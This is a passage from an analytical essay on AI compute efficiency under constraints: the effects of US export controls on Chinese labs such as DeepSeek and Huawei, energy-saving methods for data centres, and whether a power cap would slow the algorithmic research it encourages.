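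Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations. ChatGPT appeared a month after the October 2022 controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. Comparing China with the United States separates the two effects only if researchers in both countries would have reacted to ChatGPT in the same way without the controls. Adapting existing models instead of training new ones was already common in China, and many of the new efficiency topics suit that work. Still, the shift is in the direction we would expect from induced innovation. Like the patent studies, these results measure what people worked on, not how fast efficiency improved.

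### How much came from distillation

Some of the Chinese labs' apparent efficiency could have come from other companies' computation. In distillation, a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can reach a given score with much less computation because the stronger model's developer has already done most of the trial and error. The second lab looks very efficient if you count only its own electricity or chip time.

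On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

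The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distillation only from DeepSeek's own R1 series. In his essay, Amodei deliberately sets aside whether DeepSeek also distilled American models and takes the company at its word. Neither source establishes how much V3 or later models relied on American ones.

Distillation can help explain why a model scores well after relatively little training, so comparisons of total training cost for equal performance are open to doubt. But V3's architectural savings are real whatever the source of its training data. The model needs only 250 billion operations per token in training and 70 kilobytes of memory per token in use, and both figures follow from its design, which DeepSeek has published.

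A frontier lab under a power cap could not count on the same help, because nobody would have a stronger model for it to copy. It could still distil its own large models into smaller ones. That would save electricity when serving customers but do little to reduce the electricity needed to train the next frontier model.

### What Chinese labs did next

DeepSeek has continued to reduce the computation its models need. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next major series, describes a larger model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active for each token) that can handle texts of a million tokens. At that length, it needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the key-value memory that the previous version, V3.2, needed. It reduces both by compressing the record of earlier tokens further and, in some layers, reading only the parts that seem relevant. A smaller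 version, V4-Flash, needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its memory.

V4 keeps the mixture of experts, a general method of saving computation. It drops V3's limit on how many machines a token can visit, which was a workaround for the network, because DeepSeek found another way to organise the work. DeepSeek also divided the experts into smaller batches, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while it sends and receives data for others. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than good software without the technique, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

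Some of V4's methods came from outside DeepSeek. The lab trained most of V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that needs fewer training steps. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 during a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 2025 researchers at Moonshot, another Chinese lab, adapted it for large models and reported that it needed only about half the computation of the standard method. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, on one independent index in early December 2026. Muon's history fits the scarcity explanation only loosely, because a lab short of chips had good reason to develop the method further, but the original idea was not a response to export controls.

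DeepSeek's training runs have grown, but more slowly than those at the frontier. The computation in a model's main training run is roughly proportional to its active parameters times its training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro had 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion, so its run was about three times as large. A run growing at the frontier's rate of 4.5× a year would have become more than seven times as large between the two releases. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind that of the leading models.

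People at Chinese companies say openly that they need more computing power. Liang has repeatedly described access to chips as DeepSeek's greatest challenge. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested in 2025 that shortages could slow the adoption of AI by making inference scarcer or more expensive. According to an article in AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had to restrict access to R1 after its release, presumably because it could not meet demand. The same article concludes that, up to mid-2025, the controls had done little to hold back the quality of Chinese models.

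A good Chinese lab can be short of computing power even while many chips elsewhere in the country sit idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, often because state-owned companies bought them and ran the data centres badly.

DeepSeek has also put a lot of work into a different solution, using Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has no leading lab of its own to show that its chips can train and run strong models. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released Huawei versions of many of its software tools. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips.

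Chinese chips work well for inference but still struggle with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027. The plan is not official. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces it to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese newspaper.

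This is substitution, much like when Chinese suppliers stepped in after the 2007 export rule. It uses scarce engineering time, most of which goes into making another company's chip usable rather than reducing the computation a model needs. In early 2025, Brookings focused its argument on efficient algorithms and said less about how much effort a shortage can divert to replacing the missing product.

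### Short of chips but not of electricity

Huawei's own response to the controls used more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can exchange data directly with any other. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that each chip has only a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives their figures for the two systems:

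| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers, operations per second | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Power draw of the whole system | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Operations per joule | 1.24 × 10¹² | 0.54 × 10¹² |

The last row is peak speed divided by power. Huawei's CloudMatrix system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but draws 3.9 times as much power, so Nvidia's performs 2.3 times as many operations per joule. Patel and colleagues give a slightly higher ratio in their text, 2.5. A 100-megawatt site filled with CloudMatrix systems would have about 43% of the peak computing speed of one filled with Nvidia's.

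Part of the gap comes from older manufacturing. Newer processes generally produce chips that need less energy per operation, but the Netherlands, under American pressure, has blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. So the controls made Chinese hardware less energy-efficient, apart from any effect on what Huawei chose to research.

Huawei had more choice over the network design. Linking so many chips took 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back and use a lot of power. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 chips in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Patel and colleagues think the design makes sense for Huawei because China is short of advanced chips but not electricity. They say China has added an entire US grid's worth of generating capacity since 2011.

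The extra electricity is cheap compared with what it makes possible. Nvidia's system would need about 242 kilowatts to match the peak speed of Huawei's CloudMatrix, which draws 317 kilowatts more, or about 2,780 extra megawatt-hours a year. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, that electricity costs $156,000. For the capped lab in the earlier example, which had chips waiting for power, a megawatt-hour was worth about $1,140, so the same electricity would cost it $3.2 million a year in lost revenue.

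The controls probably don't explain the whole design. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and a partner company, notes that such systems take several years to design and that this one predates the spread of mixture-of-experts models. In the paper's tests, the system ran DeepSeek's R1 and produced more tokens per unit of peak computing speed than DeepSeek's own software did in published results on the H800. Huawei had learned to use its chips' capacity well. But a lab with a power cap would care about tokens per joule, and a system that does well on the first measure can still do badly on that one.

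The same difference appears on a smaller scale in DeepSeek's software. V4's tightly overlapped calculations keep a chip's processors, memory and network busy at once, so the chip reaches its power limit and has to slow down. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this "a key performance limiter", and DeepSeek asks chip designers to allow for higher power draw. The technique probably still saves energy per token, since a chip also uses electricity while it waits for data. But the request makes sense only for a lab that can get more power.

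Chinese engineers looked for ways to save what they lacked, which supports induced innovation, but the result was sometimes a system that used more electricity. A lab with a power cap and plenty of chips would have reason to do the opposite and use more chips to save electricity. It would still want V3's mixture of experts and 8-bit training, because both reduce the electricity needed for the same work, but it would have no use for CloudMatrix if it could buy Nvidia's system.

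## Which kinds of efficiency a power cap rewards

Three hypothetical AI labs each run 60,000 identical chips and do the same amount of computation today. One can't buy more chips, one can't get more electricity, and one has run out of money. Each would try to get more from what it has, but in a different way.

| Would the lab... | Short of chips | Short of power | Short of money |
|---|---|---|---|
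| run its chips slower to save energy? | No | Yes, and buy more of them | Only if it loses almost no speed |
| replace working chips early? | No | Yes, if the new ones are efficient enough | Rarely |
| accept idle chips? | No | Yes, if they draw little power | No |
| use smaller models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose each chip draws 1 kilowatt at full speed, so the 60,000 chips draw 60 megawatts. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which limiting chips' power draw cut a language model's energy use by 22–24% and its speed by 5–8%. At the midpoints of those ranges, each chip would draw about 0.72 kilowatts and do 93.5% as much work.

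- The lab short of chips would lose 6.5% of its output and gain nothing it needs.
- The lab short of power could run about 83,000 chips instead of 60,000 and get 30% more output.
- The lab short of money would cut its electricity bill by 28%. But electricity was only 7% of the yearly cost of the gigawatt site described earlier, so on those figures each unit of computation would become about 5% more expensive.

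Replacing working chips early is a closer decision. Judging by how chip life affects costs in Epoch AI's model, the chips for a gigawatt site cost around $30 billion, or $6 billion a year over five years. If a gigawatt of computing earns $10 billion a year, the lab short of power should replace its chips once new ones do at least 60% more work per watt. At the 40% yearly improvement that Epoch AI found for leading chips, that takes about a year and a half, though the lab might prefer to wait for a better chip. The lab short of money would save at most a few hundred million dollars a year on electricity by replacing its chips, so it would keep them. The lab short of chips would also keep its old ones and run any new ones alongside them.

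Idle chips waste money, but a lab that is short of power rather than money can afford them. It might keep separate groups of chips for different jobs and leave one group idle while another runs. It would have to turn the idle chips down or off, because they still draw power.

All three labs would use smaller models, because a model that needs half the operations saves chips, electricity and money. A lab would run its chips slowly and replace them early mainly if it were short of power.

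### Slower chips

A chip's power draw has two parts. Static power flows whenever the chip is on. Dynamic power comes from switching transistors, and is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. A slower chip takes longer over each operation, which cancels the effect of the lower frequency on dynamic energy. But a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, and that does save energy. If full speed and full voltage both equal 1:

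energy per operation = static share ÷ speed + dynamic share × voltage²

Suppose static power is 30% of a chip's total at full speed, and voltage can fall in proportion to speed. The chip then uses 10% less energy per operation at 90% of full speed and 25% less at 60%. At 40% of full speed the saving shrinks to 14%, because each operation takes longer and so uses more static energy. Real chips can lower their voltage only so far, so they have less room to save than this example suggests.

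Energy is easier to save when a chip is waiting for data from memory. To generate each token, a language model's chips must read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Lowering the processor's clock speed saved 20–32% of the energy used to generate answers of up to 4,000 tokens, and usually slowed generation by about 1% or less. Clock settings above 1,590 megahertz increased power draw by about 9% but barely increased speed.

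Limiting the chip's total power draw often had no effect in the same tests, because the H200 can draw 700 watts but drew less than 300 for most of this work, which kept it below the limit. Ma and colleagues used small models and a software mode that leaves the chip idle between steps, so a well-tuned commercial service would probably gain less.

Similar savings are possible in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them and adjusts its parameters. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) of Nvidia had some chips write the answers and others do the training, so each group spent part of its time waiting for the other. Lowering the clock speeds of H100s in this setup saved 24–28% of the energy per training token and slowed the work by at most 1.3%. When the same chips took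 turns at both jobs, the savings were only 5–12%. The best setting depends on the workload, so Sharma and colleagues built software that finds one during training, which saved up to 16.9%. All these figures exclude the energy used by cooling, networks and ordinary processors.

Nvidia now sells software, DSX MaxLPS, that helps labs short of power run more chips on the supply they have. Data centres usually reserve enough electricity for every rack of chips to draw its maximum at once. DSX MaxLPS reserves less, runs the chips more efficiently and shifts unused power between racks. In tests that Nvidia reports, this reduced the power reserved for a rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts on one system and from 136 to 101 on a newer one, without reducing throughput. With the same power, a site could then hold 39% more racks of the first system or 35% more of the second. Nvidia has a commercial interest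 in these results because it would also sell the extra racks.

### Newer chips and shorter numbers

New chips usually do more operations per joule because their transistors are smaller and their memory delivers data faster. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), by Chung, Wu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, provides the best independent measurements. They compared Nvidia's H100 with the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, and required both to answer equally quickly. For language models, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy per token, or did 54% more work per watt. That is slightly too little to justify early replacement in the example above.

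But the results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The older H100s sometimes did better when users needed very fast answers, because several of them could share the work. The median saving for video generation was only 4%. A separate study, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), found that the H200 used 16–39% less energy per token than the H100 on small language models. Both chips belong to the same generation, so a better processor design isn't the only way to save electricity.

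Nvidia's own claims are much larger. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims up to 10 times more inference per megawatt from the Vera Rubin platform than from Blackwell, for one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, with long prompts and long answers. For training, S&P Global (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin needs only a quarter as many chips as Blackwell to train a mixture-of-experts model. Each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly twice as much as its predecessor. If training takes equally long, the chips' total power draw falls by about half, a twofold efficiency gain compared with up to tenfold for inference.

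Nvidia also claims up to 50 times more tokens per watt for its Blackwell systems than for the previous generation. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) points out that this compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chips with 8-bit arithmetic on the old ones. The new system also used multi-token prediction, a method for producing several tokens at a time. AMD sells competing chips, but its objection is sound because much of the claimed gain could come from changes in software and number format.

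Shorter numbers save energy because the chip switches fewer transistors and moves less data, but converting to them takes extra work. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit arithmetic used a median of 30% more energy than 16-bit when a server handled 8 to 16 requests at once, but 11% less when it handled 65 to 256.

This source of savings will also run out, because the number of bits in a format can't keep halving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures progress separately for each format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their power draw took about 15 years to double. Mixing formats in the same measurement makes progress look nearly twice as fast.

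### Electricity that does no useful work

Nvidia's breakdown of a typical 100-megawatt site suggests that a lot of power is available to save:

| Where the power goes | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Cooling and other facility overhead | 20 |
| Losses in the racks | 10 |
| Failures, restarts and saving progress | 10 |
| AI work | 60 |

This is a vendor's illustration of a problem its products are meant to solve. It is also more favourable than Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips use only about 40% of a site's power, though the 60 megawatts may include ordinary processors and networks. Eliminating all three losses would give a site a one-time gain of 67% more work.

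Engineers measure facility overhead by power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A site with no overhead would score 1. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) gives a PUE of 1.09 for Google and cites an industry average of 1.54. An average site that matched Google could do 41% more computing with the same power, while Google could gain at most 9% by eliminating its remaining overhead.

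Nvidia reports a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, which uses liquid cooling throughout. The coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, so in many climates outside air can cool it again without electric chillers. Sites also lose some electricity as heat when converting it between alternating and direct current on its way to the chips, and S&P Global reports that new 400- to 800-volt direct-current systems need fewer conversions.

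Hardware failures also waste electricity. A large training run regularly saves a copy of its progress. If a chip fails, the other chips may have to go back to the last copy and repeat the work done since. More reliable equipment and faster recovery therefore save power, though a lab short of chips would want them just as much.

Whole sites can fail too. Training makes many chips start and stop together, which causes large swings in power draw. Dong Jing's *AI数据中心用电新难题*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from August 2026, describes gas turbines that cracked and batteries that wore out within weeks or months. Some sites reportedly ran only about 80% of the time. Under a limit in megawatts, a lab can't save unused power for later, so running such a site all the time would yield about 25% more computation. A yearly limit in megawatt-hours would let the lab make up the lost time, so reliability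 would matter less.

S&P Global estimates that AI chips run at 30–40% utilisation and suggests that better scheduling could bring this closer to the 70–80% that operators aim for with ordinary servers. Higher utilisation saves energy by spreading static power over more work, but doubling it wouldn't double the work per joule, because busy chips draw more power. Nvidia is adding energy-aware scheduling to its software, aiming to cut the energy used in training by up to about 25% at a similar speed.

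### Batching and caching

A chip that generates text for one user reads the model's parameters from memory for every token. If it serves 32 users together, which engineers call batching, it can use one read to generate a token for each of them. In Ma and colleagues' tests on small models, going from one user to 32 cut the energy per token more than twentyfold.

Commercial services already use batching, so they can't expect another twentyfold saving. Chung and colleagues found a three- to fivefold difference between smaller and larger batches in more realistic conditions. Large batches need more memory and make each user wait longer. One OpenAI open-weight model could serve only 64 requests at a time on one H100. Adding a second chip raised the limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%, so in this case a lab could save electricity by using more chips.

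When many requests begin with the same instructions, caching lets the server process those instructions once and reuse the result. Ma and colleagues measured about 10 to 14 millijoules for each prompt token a chip processed from scratch. With caching and identical prompts, the figure for conventional models fell below 0.5 millijoules. Real prompts overlap less, so the average saving is smaller. The compressed memory in DeepSeek's models helps with both methods because it leaves more room for other users' text.

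### Smaller models, and Google's 33-fold saving

A model that does less calculation for each token saves electricity on any chip. Chung and colleagues compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters each. The mixture-of-experts version, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token, needed 3.56 times less energy than the dense one. The unused parameters still take up memory, though. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, consumed more energy than the dense model because it had to run on more chips.

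The length of an answer matters even more. On average, models used 25 times as much energy to solve a hard science problem as to reply in a conversation. They wrote about ten times as many tokens, and each token took more energy because longer texts meant fewer could be processed together. A lab short of power would have a strong reason to train its models to reason more briefly.

The best-known energy figure for a working AI service comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. AI chips accounted for 58% of the energy, ordinary processors and memory for 25%, idle machines for 10%, and cooling and other overhead for 8%. The figure excludes training, the public internet, the user's device,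 and prompts that involve images or video.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to better use of machines, which together explain nearly all of the fall. The model improvements include mixtures of experts, shorter number formats, and smaller models distilled from Google's larger ones. To find the median, Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and takes the model that serves the middle prompt. Moving most users to a smaller model would therefore lower the median even if no model had improved.

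The starting point was also high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies about 8 watt-hours per prompt in May 2024, while an outside estimate from 2023 put a ChatGPT prompt at around 3. The Decoder, which criticises Google's approach as selective, reports independent estimates of 0.3 to 3 watt-hours or more for AI models in general. Google probably did save a lot of energy per prompt, but other labs shouldn't expect to repeat that saving every year.

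Google also made this saving without a company-wide power cap. Its electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025 while it was making its models more efficient.

### Using several sites

Linking several sites for one training run lets a lab get around a local power cap but not a national one, and it saves no electricity. Another way to deal with a local cap is to cut power use while the grid is under strain. S&P Global reports a demonstration in which a cluster of 256 chips drew 25% less power for three hours without interrupting critical work.

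### Whose research it is

Labs can use all of these methods, but they do only some of the research behind them.

| Method | Who does most of the research | Would a lab with plenty of power want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower clocks and lower voltage | Chip designers and data-centre software engineers | Only where it costs almost no speed |
| More efficient chips | Chip designers and manufacturers | Yes, mainly for speed and cost |
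| Cooling and power conversion | Equipment makers and data-centre builders | Somewhat, to lower its bills |
| Recovery and utilisation | Cloud companies, chip designers and labs | Yes |
| Batching and caching | Labs and developers of open software | Yes |
| Smaller and sparser models | Labs | Yes |

Suppliers develop most of the methods that matter mainly when power is scarce, while labs' own researchers mostly work on methods that would be worth having even if power were plentiful. A power cap may therefore move a lot of money between companies without much changing what a lab's researchers do. For example, a lab that used Nvidia's software to fit 39% more racks into a gigawatt site would spend roughly $12 billion more on chips, at the $30 billion per gigawatt estimated above, but its own engineers would only have to install and operate the system.

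Some of the suppliers' research happens well outside the AI industry. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Nvidia has set technical requirements for batteries and liquid cooling, in a programme that involves Hitachi Energy, Tesla, LG and Vertiv. Like chip designers, these suppliers would respond to a shortage that affected many of their customers, but would barely respond to a cap on one lab.

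Google is an exception because it designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and trains its own models. If Google's power were capped, the same managers would oversee most of this research and could decide, for example, to make a slower, more efficient chip and adapt the company's models to it.

### Have companies changed their targets?

If scarcity is already redirecting research, we would expect companies to be setting different goals. One such goal might be more tokens per second per megawatt, which has become a common measure of AI data centres. Chung and colleagues show that this measure is the inverse of energy per token. They measured 0.151 joules per token for one Qwen model in ordinary conversation, which gives 6.6 million tokens per second for each megawatt that reaches the chips.

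In October 2025, *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) included tokens per provisioned megawatt in a public benchmark of AI chips, alongside performance per dollar and cost per million tokens. Nvidia now recommends "revenue per megawatt" as the measure for operators. According to S&P Global, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, has raised its long-term target for performance per watt from a 1,000-fold improvement to a 10,000-fold improvement by 2040.

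Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called concern about power "the reason why we're pushing so hard on extreme codesign", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA AI Factories Boost Grid Reliability*. Extreme codesign means designing chips, networks, cooling and software together. Huang told a conference in September 2026 that Nvidia tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, The Information reported. This is fairly good evidence that the largest chip supplier takes power shortages into account.

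Nvidia's use of measures such as tokens per megawatt is weaker evidence that research has changed direction. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's chips had improved faster per watt than per dollar in data from the mid-2000s to 2025, most of which predates the AI power shortage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to prefer these measures, since tokens per megawatt leaves out the price of the chips. Similarly, Nvidia says power can be 40% of the cost of operating a data centre, but operating costs normally exclude the purchase of the chips.

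Most of the gains would also have been worth making to cut costs. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces up to 10 times more tokens per megawatt than Blackwell, at about a tenth of the cost per token. Google's figures show the same pattern for software. Energy per median prompt fell 33-fold, and the emissions that Google attributes mainly to making its machines fell 36-fold per prompt, because each prompt needed much less machine time. Google was saving chips at least as fast as electricity, as any company would if it wanted to serve more people cheaply.

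A better test is whether companies give up something else to save watts. Nvidia's plan to fill sites with more chips, each drawing less power, meets it because the customer pays for extra chips to make better use of a fixed power supply. But the software that shifts power between racks is still a developer preview, so its release is better evidence of what Nvidia expects than of what labs already do.

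There is less evidence of a change at the labs. Sharma and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips still run near their top clock speed by default, even while they wait. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) likewise describes automatic clock settings as designed to maximize performance within power and temperature limits. Labs may override these settings without saying so. An operator can lower the clock speed with a single command, so a lab short of power would have little reason to keep the default.

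## Whether a cap would slow the research it encourages

A lab's researchers have to train models to find a better training method, and training takes electricity. A power cap therefore makes efficiency research more valuable while restricting the electricity that research needs. Companies that make chips or cooling equipment hardly face this conflict, because a cap on a lab doesn't limit their own work. The conflict mostly affects research on algorithms and training software, which labs develop with their own machines.

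### Redirected effort and lost experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model algorithmic progress as the product of two inputs, research labour and computing power for research. A simple version for a capped lab adds the share of both that goes to efficiency:

efficiency research = share aimed at efficiency × F(researchers, experimental compute)

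F doubles when researchers and compute both double. If only one of them shrinks, how much F falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on recent data, that research staff and experimental compute have each been tripling every year. Suppose a cap stops a lab from adding power. Its staff still triples, but its experimental compute grows only 1.4× a year, through better chips. After one year, it has 47% of the experimental compute it would have had without the cap. The lab responds by raising the share of its research aimed at efficiency from 40% to 60%.

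- **Redirection wins.** If the two inputs matter equally and σ is 1, F falls to √0.47, or 0.68 of its uncapped level. The lab does 1.5 × 0.68 = 1.02 times as much efficiency research as it would have done without the cap.
- **Redirection loses.** If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, σ is 0 and F falls to 0.47. The lab does 1.5 × 0.47 = 0.70 times as much.

The gain is narrow and temporary, because the lab redirects its research once but falls further behind in compute every year. The table shows the amount of efficiency research after redirection, with 1 as the level without a cap.

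| How easily researchers replace compute | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.6) | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Labs also have limited room to shift more of their research to efficiency. A lab that already devotes 40% of its research to efficiency can multiply that share by at most 2.5. If σ is 1, then after three years under the cap, even a lab that worked only on efficiency would be doing 20% less efficiency research than it would have done without the cap.

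Extra research also brings diminishing returns, because teams working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli includes this effect in a similar model. It reduces both the gain from redirection and the loss from missing compute, so it doesn't change which is larger.

How much efficiency gains would slow depends on how closely they follow research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, both have grown about threefold a year. If efficiency kept matching the growth of research effort and σ were 1, the capped lab's total research effort would grow by √(3 × 1.4), or 2.05×, a year, and its algorithmic progress would gradually slow to about that rate. That is a third slower than before, whereas a typical lab would need its algorithms to improve at least 70% faster to make up for frozen power. The calibration comes from a period when every input was growing steadily,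 so it is only a rough guide to the effects of a freeze.

A lab that uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could roughly double its research compute by no longer serving them. At the growth rates above, this would make up for 11 months of the cap, but the lab would lose most of its revenue. A lab with investors to satisfy might well cut experiments before customer service.

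### How much compute an innovation needs

A smaller budget for experiments does less harm if the important experiments are small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much computation algorithmic innovations take. It catalogues 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some carried over from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the hardware.

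Some of the most important innovations took little computing power. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 30% utilisation could repeat them all in under five hours.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under various limits on computing. They could have developed about half using no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They could also have developed about half on hardware no faster than eight H100s.

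Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation to develop because they do the same mathematics faster. Researchers can test such a method without training a whole model, since they already know that the answer will be the same. They may still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, took hardware equal to about fifty H100s. A power cap leaves a lab with the chips it has, so it would slow this kind of research least, and much of this research saves electricity.

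But innovations are requiring more computation. Among those that needed more than a negligible amount, the number of operations used grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year, while computing per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s.

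That is still small for a frontier lab. The 100-megawatt site in the opening example performs about 3 × 10²⁶ useful operations a year, enough for 300 such projects if it did nothing else. If requirements kept growing 2.53× a year while better chips raised the site's output 1.4× a year, the site could run only about 50 projects a year after another three years.

These figures leave out a lot of computation, especially on failed experiments. Papers report what worked, and sometimes a few things that didn't, but rarely the months of trial and error that led to the results. If researchers used ten times as much computation as they reported, the growing requirements would reach any given level about two and a half years sooner.

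The catalogue also counts only the work that introduced each innovation. Checking that a method still works in a large model can take far more computation, and often happens later, in someone else's paper. A lab is unlikely to use a method in an expensive training run if nobody has tried it at a reasonable size. The catalogue leaves out closed models as well, so it may miss the innovations that the largest labs consider most valuable. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or other training after the main run.

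The figures measure how much computation researchers used, which could be well above what they needed, because researchers tend to use the machines they have. Barnett found that experiments with more hardware also used more operations. Under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose ideas that take little computation to test.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A frontier lab with frozen power would have thousands of times as many chips as the strictest limits in the analysis allow, so it could certainly keep producing innovations like those in the catalogue. But the catalogue gives equal weight to all 36 innovations. If most of the progress came from a few that needed scale, a lab could keep half of the innovations and still lose most of the progress.

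### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team mostly at MIT, tries to measure how much each innovation contributed to the estimated 22,000× gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. It uses the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the computation needed to match earlier performance.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, replacing parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most replacements less than doubled the computation. They then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap.

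For improvements it didn't test, the team used other researchers' estimates of 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76×, which is still 290 times too small.

They explain this by saying that some gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and found that the error fell faster for the Transformers as computation increased. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. However, the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size.

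Extending these lines to the training runs of 2023 gives a gain of 352× for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers. The other scale-dependent innovation was a better way to divide computation between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional computation for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase model size and training data equally. This change gave a further gain of 3.7× at 2023 scale.

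Together, these two innovations give about 1,300×. With everything else included, the reconstructed total is 3,360×. Gains multiply, so the team used logarithms to compare their shares:

ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360 = 7.18 ÷ 8.12 = 88%

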